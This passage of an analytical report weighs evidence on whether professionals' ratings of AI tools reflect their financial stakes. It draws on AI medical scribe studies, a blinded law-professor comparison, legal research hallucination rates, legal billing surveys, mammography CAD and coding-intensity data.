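The 94.7% from Davis is compatible with the VHA scores because a note can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An AI draft that is clear, complete and well organised but wrongly states that the patient has diabetes might lose three points for accuracy on the VHA's questionnaire and score 47 out of 50. A doctor at Davis gave this same error a 4 for potential harm, so the draft would have counted among the worst 5.3% there. A rambling draft with no factual errors would do badly on the VHA's questionnaire and well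 at Davis. The Davis pilot had no human notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether 94.7% is better or worse than doctors manage on their own.

The Davis doctors may also have missed errors. They were at the visit, which gave them an advantage over an outside rater, but they filled in the form from memory a few hours later, in a median of 38 seconds. Omissions are especially easy to miss because a note with something missing can still read smoothly. Anderson's own 2025 study of five scribes found an average of three errors per case that could have done a patient moderate or severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. The Davis doctors reported about one error rated 3 or higher for every six notes. The two studies used different cases and definitions, and the Davis form recorded at most one error of each kind, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a difference of about 18 to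 1.

That could be evidence that the volunteers had a stake in the scribe, since they were early adopters who probably hoped it would work. It could equally result from busy people checking their own drafts. If outside doctors rated the same 356 drafts with access to the recordings, their ratings would show how many errors the volunteers missed, but not why.

The Suki study is easier to compare with the VHA's because both used versions of the PDQI-9 and blinded raters. Converted to Suki's five-point average, the VHA gap is 0.86 points. One likely reason for the difference is sound quality. Palm and colleagues left out recordings too poor to produce a transcript, which may have excluded visits like the VHA's noisy one. Because AI scribes leave out speech they can't pick up, sound quality may also help explain why thoroughness was the AI's worst quality relative to humans at the VHA and its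 greatest strength in the Suki study.

Without the noisy visit, the VHA gap is still 0.49 points, about ten times Suki's. The VHA tested 11 scribes, while Suki tested only its own, which may be better than most. The human authors also differed. In the Suki study, one reviewer in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the human note 88% of the time, while both orthopaedic reviewers preferred the AI's by a wide margin. Each specialty had only one author, so Palm and colleagues cannot tell whether AI is worse at obstetric notes or their obstetrician was unusually good at writing them.

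The blinding may also have been weaker than it sounds. Reviewers saw the two notes labeled "Model 1" and "Model 2", and each label seems to have referred to the same source at every visit. A reviewer who decided early that Model 1 was wordy but thorough could have carried that impression through all 20 visits. One cardiology reviewer scored everything lower than the others did, but this did not affect the comparison because the same person scored both notes.

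All of the researchers had commercial ties to Suki. Those ties could have influenced which recordings they excluded, whom they hired to write the human notes, and why they called the AI's quality "comparable" when it scored lower. But each choice also has an ordinary explanation. For example, software cannot write a note without a transcript, which could explain the exclusions. Palm and colleagues also reported that their product hallucinated more often than doctors did. The two studies differ so much in design that the gap between their results is very weak evidence about the effect of commercial ties.

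Other comparisons have also favoured AI or found no difference. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a trial at an outpatient clinic, reports that AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, while clinicians' notes on the same appointments averaged 34.6. It compared only 18 pairs of notes, but the human notes reflected the clinic's current practice, which avoids one of the VHA study's main weaknesses. The AI's lead came mostly from thoroughness and organisation. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study of 710 emergency visits that compared an AI scribe with human scribes. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

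### Law professors' blind choices

The clearest win for AI in a blinded comparison comes from law teaching. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers picked 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could look things up in the textbook.

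The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and had to choose the one they would rather give to a student. When a pair included one AI answer and one professor's answer, they chose the AI's 75% of the time, and each of the 16 judges did so at least 56% of the time. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. They flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers, on average, and 3.5% of the AI's. They flagged nearly 40% of one professor's answers.

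Salinas and colleagues tried to stop style from deciding the result. They told the AI systems to match the length of the professors' answers (usually 50 to 108 words) and standardised the formatting. They also used seven features of the text, including length, structure and confidence of tone, to predict which answer would win. The AI won more often than these features predicted, so content probably explains at least some of the preference. But a formula based on word counts and sentence patterns will miss much of what makes an answer sound polished.

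To test whether the judges were choosing by taste rather than quality, the researchers checked how often two judges who saw the same pair made the same choice. They agreed more often than a general liking for the AI's answers would explain by itself. Agreement was highest on policy questions, at about 77%. This suggests that the judges share a standard of good work, though they could still all overlook the same mistake.

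The AI faced weaker competition than readers might expect from law professors, because the researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. These limits are realistic for a conversation after class, and a student deciding whether to ask the professor or the AI would face much the same choice. The result does not show that AI would beat a professor who had several hours and could do research.

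The sample was also self-selected, since only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part. These 16 also seem to be co-authors of the paper, because it lists exactly 16 authors from 14 law schools besides Stanford. They therefore had some interest in a striking result, but blinding made it hard for them to favour one. Their other interests conflicted, since an AI tutor could spare professors a lot of repetitive questions but also does part of the job for which students respect them. If wounded pride had influenced the judges more and they had recognised the AI's style, they would have marked it down.

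Salinas and colleagues collected the ratings in August 2025, so both systems are now old. To cover newer ones, the researchers had another AI model judge the answers, after checking that it agreed with the professors' majority about as well as the best-matching human judge did. The AI judge rated every AI system above the professors and ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first. AI judges have biases, such as favouring long answers, so the exact ranking is less certain than the professors' verdict. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that he is not advocating "wholesale adoption of AI tutors", but that blanket scepticism may be just as unwarranted.

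### Tests of legal research tools

Mistakes matter more in AI-assisted legal research than in short answers for students, because a lawyer can face sanctions for citing a case that does not exist. In 2024, Stanford's Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before they answer. Some vendors had advertised this method as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) report in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* that leading tools from companies such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis hallucinated more than 17% of the time. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, puts the share of incorrect or unsupported answers at 17% to 33%. Williams also cites separate research in which general-purpose models had error rates of 58% to 82% on questions about case law.

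Retrieval probably helped a great deal, but the strongest advertising was wrong. The researchers did not need blinded raters to show this, because they could check whether each cited case existed and supported the claim. The 17% hallucination rate disproves a promise of no hallucinations, but it does not show that a lawyer working alone would make fewer mistakes, because the researchers did not give lawyers the same questions.

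These results describe tools from 2024 and should not be used as error rates for current ones. Newer evidence is patchy. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argued in 2026 that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, with methods too different to compare. These studies do not grade how serious the errors are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. The New York State Bar Association tells lawyers to vet their tools for accuracy but has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Legal Research Bench, which has 413 research questions and marking items written by attorneys, could help fill this gap. A public database has logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal work, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without a count of all the work that lawyers and litigants do with AI.

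Williams also points out that lawyers can check the citations in a draft, but to find a precedent the AI overlooked, they would have to redo the research. Similarly, blinded raters who see only the finished work will catch some false statements but few omissions, so they may overrate a fluent but incomplete draft even if they have no stake in it. Palm and colleagues reduced this risk by giving reviewers the recordings.

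### Favourable ratings that survive blinding

In blinded ratings, AI notes scored lower than human notes at the VHA and slightly lower in the Suki study, but AI answers scored much higher than law professors' answers. None of these results shows how much blinding changed the ratings, because experts would have to rate the same work both with and without knowing its source.

Suppose doctors who don't know that an AI wrote a set of notes rate them 3.6 out of 5 on average, and doctors who are told rate them 3.9. The label has added 0.3 points, but this could come from a general enthusiasm for AI. If doctors who will lose their scribe after a bad review give the labelled notes 4.1, and doctors with nothing to lose give them 3.7, then the 0.4-point difference between those two groups is a stake effect. This calculation doesn't depend on how the blinded score compares with the score for human notes.

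Blinded comparisons can still show whether a particular endorsement goes too far. Judging by the VHA results, an executive who claimed that AI scribes in general write notes as good as a clinician's would be overrating them. A doctor who says that a scribe's drafts are worth having might not be overrating them, because drafts that need correcting could still save effort, and the doctor may feel that they save time too. The Suki reviewers, who couldn't know for certain which notes were written by AI, gave the human notes higher scores for accuracy but preferred the AI notes more often. So a doctor who likes a scribe's notes despite their errors may simply value thoroughness over accuracy and brevity, without being influenced by any savings.

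The law study is harder to reconcile with the claim that experts overrate AI. Its 16 professors could not see which answers came from AI, and their verdict largely agreed with a recommendation to use an AI tutor for quick questions about contract law. An observer might reasonably suspect that recommendation from a professor, who would gain free time from the tutor, and this is a good reason to run a blinded test.

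## Surveys of lawyers and their clients under hourly billing

Law is a useful test of whether people endorse AI tools according to what they stand to gain or lose, because the same tool can help some people and hurt others. A lawyer who bills by the hour may lose money when a tool saves an hour, while the client should get a smaller bill. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee keeps the fee and gets the hour back. The law professors who preferred AI answers draw a salary, so an AI tutor that saved them an hour would not cut their pay.

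### Ten hours of contract review

Suppose a contract review takes ten hours and an AI tool cuts it to six. One lawyer charges $400 an hour and another charges a fixed $4,000.

| Fee | Hours worked | Client pays | Firm earns per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, without AI | 10 | $4,000 | $400 |
| Hourly, with AI | 6 | $2,400 | $400 |
| Fixed, without AI | 10 | $4,000 | $400 |
| Fixed, with AI | 6 | $4,000 | $667 |

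The hourly lawyer loses $1,600 but can earn it back by selling the four hours saved to another client. The fixed-fee lawyer can sell those hours too, and still has the full $4,000. The tool therefore leaves the fixed-fee lawyer $1,600 better off than the hourly one, whatever the saved time is worth.

If financial stakes drove ratings, fixed-fee lawyers should rate the tool higher than hourly lawyers do. An hourly lawyer with clients waiting has no financial reason to dislike it, because the hours it saves can be billed to someone else. An hourly lawyer who is short of work has the strongest reason to rate it harshly, but would probably complain about errors and the time spent checking its output rather than lost revenue.

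Clients who pay by the hour should be the most enthusiastic about AI that saves lawyers time, while clients on a fixed fee gain nothing until they renegotiate the fee. But clients also negotiate with their law firms over price, which gives them a reason to claim that AI saves lawyers a lot of time and that firms have passed on too little of the saving.

### Who ran the surveys

Nearly all the surveys come from companies that sell software or services to lawyers. Bloomberg Law surveyed law firm lawyers about AI in 2024 and 2025. Everlaw's *Generative AI’s Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* covers a survey the company ran with the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), which represents in-house lawyers (those employed by the company they advise). Pasternak's *New Research* (2026) describes a later Everlaw survey. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* summarises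 surveys by Clio and 8am, and ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech, but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* covers research by Axiom.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law, 2024 and 2025 | Legal research and AI tools | Law firm lawyers | 75% expected more automated workflows, 37% saw them |
| Clio, 2026 | Software for running a law firm | US solo and small firms | About a third earn more because of AI |
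| 8am, 2026 | Billing and payment software | Over 1,300 legal professionals | 6% say clients push for AI-linked cost cuts |
| ACC and Everlaw, 2025 | Software for searching legal documents | 657 in-house professionals in 30 countries | 59% saw no savings from their law firms' use of AI |
| Everlaw and Wakefield Research, 2026 | The same | 300 US in-house professionals | 8% saw no such savings |
| Axiom | Lawyers for hire, as an alternative to law firms | General counsel (companies' chief lawyers) | 6% of firms cut fees because of AI, 34% charge extra for it |

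Most of these companies would benefit from a finding that AI works. Robbie (2026), in *87% of in-house teams couldn’t work without AI*, reports that the legal AI company Legora, which isn't in the table, found that more than eight in ten in-house departments consider AI essential to their daily work. Axiom has a different interest, since it gains customers if companies think law firms overcharge. A sponsor's interest doesn't determine a survey's results, though, and Bloomberg Law and Everlaw both published results in 2025 that were disappointing for AI.

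### Enthusiasm among lawyers who bill by the hour

Lawyers expected more from AI in 2024 than they reported seeing a year later in every category Bloomberg Law asked about. For example, 39% expected AI to increase the use of alternatives to hourly billing, but only 9% reported this in 2025. Most respondents in 2025 reported "no change" in each category. Bloomberg Law's main explanation is that it was too early to tell, though it also mentions vendor hype.

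In 2024, lawyers at firms that mostly bill by the hour were too optimistic in their forecasts about AI, at least for the first year, much like the outside experts who forecast the results of METR's programming trial. If fear for their revenue had shaped their forecasts, they would have been pessimistic. However, Bloomberg Law asked what would change, not whether the tools were good. Some respondents also expected AI to increase the time lawyers spent on billable work, so they may not have seen it as a threat to their income.

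Lawyers also readily report saving time. In another Everlaw survey from 2025, nearly half of legal professionals said that AI saved them one to five hours a week. ComplexDiscovery equates this with more than 30 working days a year, but that is true only at the top of the range, since five hours a week adds up to about 32 eight-hour days a year and one hour a week to six and a half. The savings are respondents' own estimates, which the surveys did not check against time records.

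Large firms describe strong demand for AI. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology reported using legal AI. Dan Surowiec, chief information officer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, said he had "never experienced this kind of pull for new technology". Katrina Dittmer, a director of legal innovation at Eversheds Sutherland, said that getting lawyers to adopt earlier technology had sometimes felt like "pushing a rock uphill", whereas now they ask to join pilots. But their jobs give both a professional interest in the technology's success. The firms also chose which questions to answer in a survey they use to compare themselves with competitors.

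Harrington argues in *Show Me the Incentives* that hourly billing penalises efficiency and that lawyers are responding rationally. The article also cites a survey in which more than 80% of leaders at midsize firms reported fear of AI among their lawyers, mostly about its reliability. Careful lawyers who have read about invented citations would be expected to have such doubts, and even Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, has had to apologise to a judge for a filing full of errors. But hourly lawyers protecting their income would be expected to raise the same doubts, so the survey cannot separate the two motives.

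Hourly lawyers may also have less to lose than the example suggests, because firms don't bill for every hour they record. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) covers billing records from more than 60,000 law firms, mostly small and midsized American ones. Those with 11 or more employees billed only 49% of their recorded hours in the first half of 2026. If AI removes an hour that a firm would not have billed, the firm loses no revenue.

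That share was up from 44% a year earlier. These firms billed nearly 12% more hours while recording slightly fewer, so their hourly income grew as AI spread, though the records don't show what part AI played. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), an October 2026 report by Clio goes further and concludes that AI is raising billable hours. If so, many lawyers who bill by the hour have a financial reason to like AI after all.

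### Clients' reports of savings

In the ACC and Everlaw survey of June and July 2025, 59% of clients had noticed no savings and 15% were not sure. Faster work was reported by 20%, fewer billable hours for some tasks by 13%, and lower total costs than for similar past matters by 7%.

The same people were much more positive about their own AI. Among them, 92% reported increased efficiency as a benefit, but only 24% were satisfied with how their law firms were adopting AI. Their stake in the savings could explain the difference, because in-house lawyers keep the time that their own tools save but have to negotiate for any time saved at a law firm. The difference may also arise because they see their own work directly but see only the law firm's invoice.

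About a tenth of the survey's respondents worked in legal operations, which includes managing the department's spending. Among them, 84% expected AI to have a significant or transformative impact on in-house teams, compared with 67% of in-house lawyers below the rank of general counsel. They were also the least satisfied with their law firms' use of AI (19%, against 27% of general counsel). A stake in cutting costs would produce this pattern, and the 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance even with only about 70 legal operations staff. Knowledge could also produce it, since people who study invoices and workflows may have a better idea of what software could save.

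In Everlaw's 2026 survey, only 8% of respondents had seen no savings from their law firms' use of AI, while 23% described the savings as slight, 56% as moderate and 13% as significant. Pasternak concludes that law firms are passing savings along. Part of the change is probably real, because AI improved a great deal between the surveys and clients had become more aware that their firms used it.

But a fall from 59% to 8% in little more than a year is too large to take at face value. Everlaw used a different pollster, sample and set of answers. The four answers from 2026 add up to 100% and include no one who was unsure, although 15% had chosen "not sure" in 2025. Clients who didn't know either had to guess or were not counted. The option of "slight" savings also gave polite respondents an easy alternative to "none".

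### Why 59% saw no savings

One possibility is that AI had not saved the law firms much time. Of the clients who had seen no savings, 48% thought that AI still needed too much human oversight. ComplexDiscovery gives an invented example in which AI helps a junior lawyer draft a court motion in 30 minutes instead of three hours, but a partner then spends 90 minutes checking it. The net saving is one hour. (It would be larger if the partner would have spent time checking a human draft as well.)

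The client could still pay more, because partners charge more than junior lawyers. At $600 an hour for the junior lawyer and $1,200 for the partner, three hours of human drafting costs $1,800. With AI, the drafting costs $300 and the checking costs $1,800, for a total of $2,100. ComplexDiscovery reports that no published study has measured how much time AI saves in legal practice after lawyers check its work, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

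Another possibility is that firms kept the savings. Among clients who had seen no savings, 58% said that law firms had not adjusted their pricing. In Clio's survey, 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms said they had not changed their prices to account for AI. A firm that leaves a fixed fee unchanged keeps the whole saving, but one that leaves its hourly rate unchanged passes the whole saving to the client, because it bills fewer hours. The North Carolina Bar Association calls this an "unplanned discount".

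A firm that bills by the hour can keep the saving by raising its rate. Average rates for associates (junior lawyers) at the largest US firms have risen 33% since 2023, to $798 an hour, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). At the old rate of about $600, a ten-hour job cost about $6,000. If AI cuts the job to seven and a half hours, the client pays $5,985 at the new rate, almost the same as before.

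Whether the firm has kept the saving in this case depends on why it raised its rate, which the client can't tell from the invoice. If the rate would have reached $798 anyway, the job would have cost $7,980 without AI, and the client has saved almost $2,000. If the firm raised its rate because AI made each hour more productive, the firm has taken nearly all the benefit.

Clients may also have saved money without knowing it. In the ACC and Everlaw survey, 59% did not know whether their law firms used AI on their matters. Since 59% also reported no savings, roughly 18% or more of the sample must have given both answers, and those clients could hardly have known whether AI had affected their bills. Few legal departments track outcome measures, according to Everlaw's *81% of CLOs Say GenAI Accelerates Legal Work*, and a client without a record of similar past jobs has nothing to compare a bill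 with.

All three explanations probably apply to some clients. But so many clients didn't know their firms used AI that the 59% is better evidence of what clients noticed than of what AI saved. It shouldn't count as proof that lawyers overrate their tools.

### Pressure from clients

In 2025, 80% of in-house departments neither encouraged nor required their law firms to use AI. Some of the largest clients have since begun to demand more. Human Resources Director, citing the Financial Times, reports that Goldman Sachs asked law firms to disclose how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings. Citigroup has begun asking firms that bid for work how much they save through AI. Its global head of legal, Adam Meshel, expects costs to "come down significantly per transaction".

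These requests give law firms new reasons to misstate how much time AI saves them. If a firm tells an existing client that AI saves 30% of its time, the client may demand a 30% discount, so the firm has a reason to give a low figure. It has a reason to promise a high figure when bidding against competitors. The same partner could therefore give different figures for the same tool, and neither would be good evidence of how much time it saves.

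Client pressure on law firms to use AI seems to be concentrated among big companies. In 2025, 28% of legal departments at companies with at least $10 billion in revenue encouraged firms to use AI, compared with 15% at companies with less than $1 billion. In 8am's survey, only 6% of respondents said that clients were explicitly pushing for AI-linked cost cuts, perhaps because the sample included few lawyers who work for Wall Street banks.

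In a survey covered by Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, 37% of clients who wanted their law firms to use AI cited cost efficiencies as a reason, 37% cited time savings, and 27% cited better accuracy. Client demand is therefore weak evidence that a law firm's AI is accurate.

In-house lawyers are under pressure from their own employers too. In a poll of 530 senior legal decision-makers for Axiom, 78% of legal departments had been told to implement AI without dedicated funding. A manager in that position might exaggerate the savings to show compliance, or understate them to support a request for a budget.

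### Law firms that invest in AI

Some law firms now have a large stake in their own AI tools. On November 5, 2026, the international firm A&O Shearman announced a $1.1 billion commitment to AI over five years. Most of it is lawyers' time, because each practice will spend at least 3% of its time developing AI tools and services, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). LawFuel estimates that 3% of the firm's revenue over the five years is about $555 million. The firm has not disclosed how much of the total is cash. Kirkland & Ellis, another very large firm, plans to spend $500 million on its own AI platform over three to four years.

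Investments like these can outweigh the usual effect of hourly billing. Most of A&O Shearman's fees are still hourly, so a tool that saves time could reduce its revenue. But the firm has publicly committed $1.1 billion and would be embarrassed if its tools turned out to be poor. Its fixed-fee income has also risen 15% in two years, partly because of AI, which gives it a growing financial reason to like the tools.

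The firm advertises that 96% of its partners used its AI tools in September 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright, another international firm, reports that 80% of its lawyers have adopted legal AI. These figures may help attract clients who expect their lawyers to use AI. But like the adoption figures from the Copilot trials, they could include people who tried a tool only once.

A law firm can also have ties to an outside vendor. A&O Shearman says it was the first firm to introduce generative AI across its whole business, when it adopted the legal AI product Harvey in 2022. Because it championed Harvey early, some of its reputation depends on the product's success. Owning shares in a vendor would create a more direct financial stake, but LawFuel's article on the firm's spending and products doesn't cover shareholdings.

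### Comparing fee arrangements directly

None of the surveys reported here splits lawyers' opinions of AI by how they charge. That comparison would test the example at the start of this section most directly, but a simple split could easily mislead, because how firms charged depended heavily on the type of work in the billing records that Ambrogi describes. In those records, 47.7% of firms billed only by the hour and 10.3% only by flat fee. Flat fees made up 87.7% of invoices at traffic-law firms and 64% at immigration firms, but only 6.7% in civil litigation and 0.8% in workers' compensation.

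Traffic and immigration cases tend to be routine, and AI may be better at routine work. If flat-fee lawyers rated it higher, they could be right about their own cases. A fairer comparison would stay within one practice area, such as bankruptcy or criminal defence, where about half of firms' bills are flat fees. Researchers could also go to the 42% of firms that use both kinds of fee, ask the same lawyers how much time a tool saved on their hourly and flat-fee cases, and check the answers against time records.

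A change in how lawyers are paid would provide an even better test. Morgan Stanley plans to move most of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives such as fixed fees by the end of 2026. Researchers could ask the lawyers who do this work to rate the accuracy of their AI tools before and after the switch, and ask colleagues whose clients still pay by the hour to do the same. If only the lawyers who stopped billing by the hour began to rate the same tools as more accurate, the change in their financial interest would be the most likely reason.

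## Billing records and vendor payments in medicine

American radiologists went through a change of this kind in 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD, an early form of AI, marks areas of the image that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether they need a closer look.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

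The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. By 2008, they used it for 74% of screening mammograms for Medicare patients. CAD came to cost more than $400 million a year.

Good evidence on its accuracy came later. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, published in 2015, covers 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which women had a breast cancer diagnosis within a year.

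| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD did not improve accuracy on any of these measures, even after the researchers left out each radiologist's first year of using it. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower with CAD. For a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers unaided, that would mean catching about 78% with CAD, though the confidence interval runs from 67% to almost 87%.

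The study did not assign CAD at random, so these comparisons could be misleading. The 107 radiologists typically used it for more than 90% of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been unusual. Radiologists with CAD also found slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, the earliest form of breast cancer (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.9). That may be a benefit, although some of these cancers would never have caused harm. The study is strong evidence that CAD did not greatly improve accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it made radiologists worse.

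The timing suggests that payment drove adoption, because CAD was little used in the three years after its approval and use rose sharply once Medicare paid more. But other factors may also have contributed. Clinics were switching from film to digital mammography in the same years, which made CAD easier to use because nobody had to scan the films first. Some early studies had found that CAD helped. Radiologists also had reason to fear lawsuits over missed cancers, and may have seen a second check as an easy way to protect themselves. Hospitals on fixed budgets gained nothing from the higher fee, so comparing their use of CAD with other hospitals' would help to separate the effect of payment from these other factors.

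Even if the fee did cause the rise, we cannot tell from adoption figures whether radiologists overrated CAD. A clinic that thought it slightly useful might have bought it once Medicare covered the cost, and a clinic that thought it useless might have bought it for the income. In other clinics, the income may have made radiologists sincerely more confident in the software.

In 2017, Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD and folded it into the fee for the mammogram. A sharp fall in use afterward would have supported the payment explanation, but continued use would be only weak evidence against it, since clinics that already own the software lose almost nothing by leaving it on.

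CAD is also an imperfect precedent for tools that promise to cut costs. It added a step to the radiologist's work and a charge to the bill, so the financial incentive to use it was extra revenue rather than savings.

### How an AI scribe can raise a bill

Doctors cannot charge a fee for using an AI scribe, but its notes can support a higher bill. American doctors bill most office visits at one of a few levels, based on how complex their decisions were or how long the visit took. A doctor might treat a patient's diabetes and also adjust a blood pressure drug, but write down only the diabetes. A scribe that records both may justify a higher level, which raises coding intensity and makes the bill more accurate. If the scribe instead lists a condition that the patient only mentioned in passing, coding intensity and the bill may also rise, but with no extra work behind the increase.

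The difference per visit is small, perhaps $10 to $40. But a doctor who has 3,000 visits a year and bills one in ten at a level worth $30 more would bring in an extra $9,000 a year.

Scribe companies originally promised to give doctors their time back, and they now also advertise higher revenue, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). *Policy brief*, an article about a "coding arms race", gives the example of Ambience, whose July 2025 funding announcement promoted its scribe's effect on "revenue-cycle performance". Competition may be one reason, because Doximity has released a free scribe, and a vendor that charges for one has to offer more than a transcript.

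Some doctors also seem to value AI scribes for help with billing. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyses clinicians' online comments about AI notes. Several doubted that scribes let them see more patients, and many valued scribes for complete notes, help with coding and wording that payers require. Their praise for a scribe may therefore have little to do with its clinical accuracy.

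Hospitals also buy separate coding software, which scans the whole patient record and proposes codes. It can cut costs as well as raise revenue. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a brief from the US Government Accountability Office, cites one developer's report that its software was more than 95% accurate in a five-hospital system and cut the emergency departments' coding costs by over $1 million a year. The accuracy figure comes from the company selling the software, and software that is 95% accurate could still be biased toward higher bills if most of its errors raised them.

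### The UCSF revenue estimate

The most careful estimate of the revenue from AI scribes at a single health system comes from UCSF. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) used records from January 2023 to April 2025 to compare 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. They measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a fixed rate to set its price. Adopters' weekly billing rose by 1.81 units more than their colleagues' did, which UCSF describes as a 5.8% increase. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 a unit, that is $3,044 a year per doctor if the gain holds for all 52 weeks.

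Higher codes probably account for less than half of the 1.81 extra units a week. Adopters billed only 0.04 more units per visit, worth about $1.30, so a doctor would need 45 visits a week to gain that much from coding alone. The records contain roughly ten visits a week per doctor, and even at twice that number, coding would explain only 0.8 units. The rest probably came from extra visits, since adopters had 0.80 more of them a week, although UCSF did not require them to see more patients.

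The doctors chose whether and when to start using a scribe, and some may have started because they were about to expand their clinics. Adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends beforehand, which eases concern about some other differences between them but does not rule out this possibility. The share of adopters' claims that insurers denied did not rise relative to other doctors' claims. That is consistent with accurate coding, but insurers can pay a claim first and dispute it later. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra units reflect more care, better coding or inflated coding.

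Other estimates vary widely. The $167 a month that Rotenstein and colleagues found at five health systems is about $2,000 a year. The system that Bruce describes gained about $12,000 a year per provider. This may be the case that Axios attributes to KLAS Research, a company that evaluates health care software. In that case, Suki's scribe raised monthly revenue by as much as $1,000 per provider. Ambience advertises $13,000 a year per clinician.

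The two lower figures come from comparisons with doctors who had no scribe, and vendors have an incentive to publicise their most successful customers. But Holmgren and Rotenstein priced the work at Medicare's rates, and private insurers usually pay more, so exaggeration does not explain the whole gap. A hospital manager who has seen only the vendors' figures may still expect four to six times as much revenue as these comparisons support.

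### Six health systems before and after

The market research company Trilliant Health looked directly at coding intensity in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, which covers six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. The table shows the share of office visits that each system billed at the two highest levels in 2018 and 2024.

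| Health system | Established patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% to 67.2% | 51.3% to 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% to 52.7% | 42.9% to 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% to 72.9% | 60.5% to 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% to 60.2% | 44.5% to 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% to 64.6% | 47.5% to 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% to 57.7% | 43.7% to 60.2% |

The share rose everywhere, but the analysis has no comparison group, and much of the rise might have happened without scribes. Use of AI scribes accelerated only towards the end of the period. In doctors' offices nationally, the second-highest code for established patients had already risen from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a code, putting less weight on recording the patient's history and examination and more on the difficulty of the decision or the total time. The rules also abolished the lowest code for new patients.

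Trilliant Health thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to bill too little, because their notes were incomplete or because they feared accusations of fraud. It argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This argument is weak, because six health systems that buy similar software and face similar prices could all gradually start billing higher codes without anyone conspiring or intending to overcharge.

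Sicker patients don't obviously explain the pattern either. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of high-level bills for established patients rose most in a category that includes check-ups and other visits not prompted by a current illness, from 46.6% to 62.9%.

### Anaemia codes and blood transfusions

The insurers' case relies more on hospital admissions. Hospitals usually receive a fixed price for each admission, based on the patient's main problem, and the price goes up if the record lists certain complications. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed three years of claims, up to March 2025, for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. The association's member companies insure about one in three Americans.

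In the tenth of hospitals where complex admissions grew fastest, they rose from 46.8% to 59.8% of all admissions, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere. Wennberg and colleagues chose the first group for its growth, so some gap would appear even if hospitals varied only by chance. That group also started from a lower level. Both points weaken their interpretation of the gap as a sign that something unusual happened at those hospitals.

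Comparing diagnoses with treatment is more informative. Women who lose a lot of blood in childbirth can develop anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, and doctors may treat it with a transfusion. The researchers compared hospitals where the anaemia code had become at least 30% more common with the other hospitals.

| Hospitals | Maternity admissions with the anaemia code | Maternity admissions with a transfusion |
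|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the code | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Little or no growth | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

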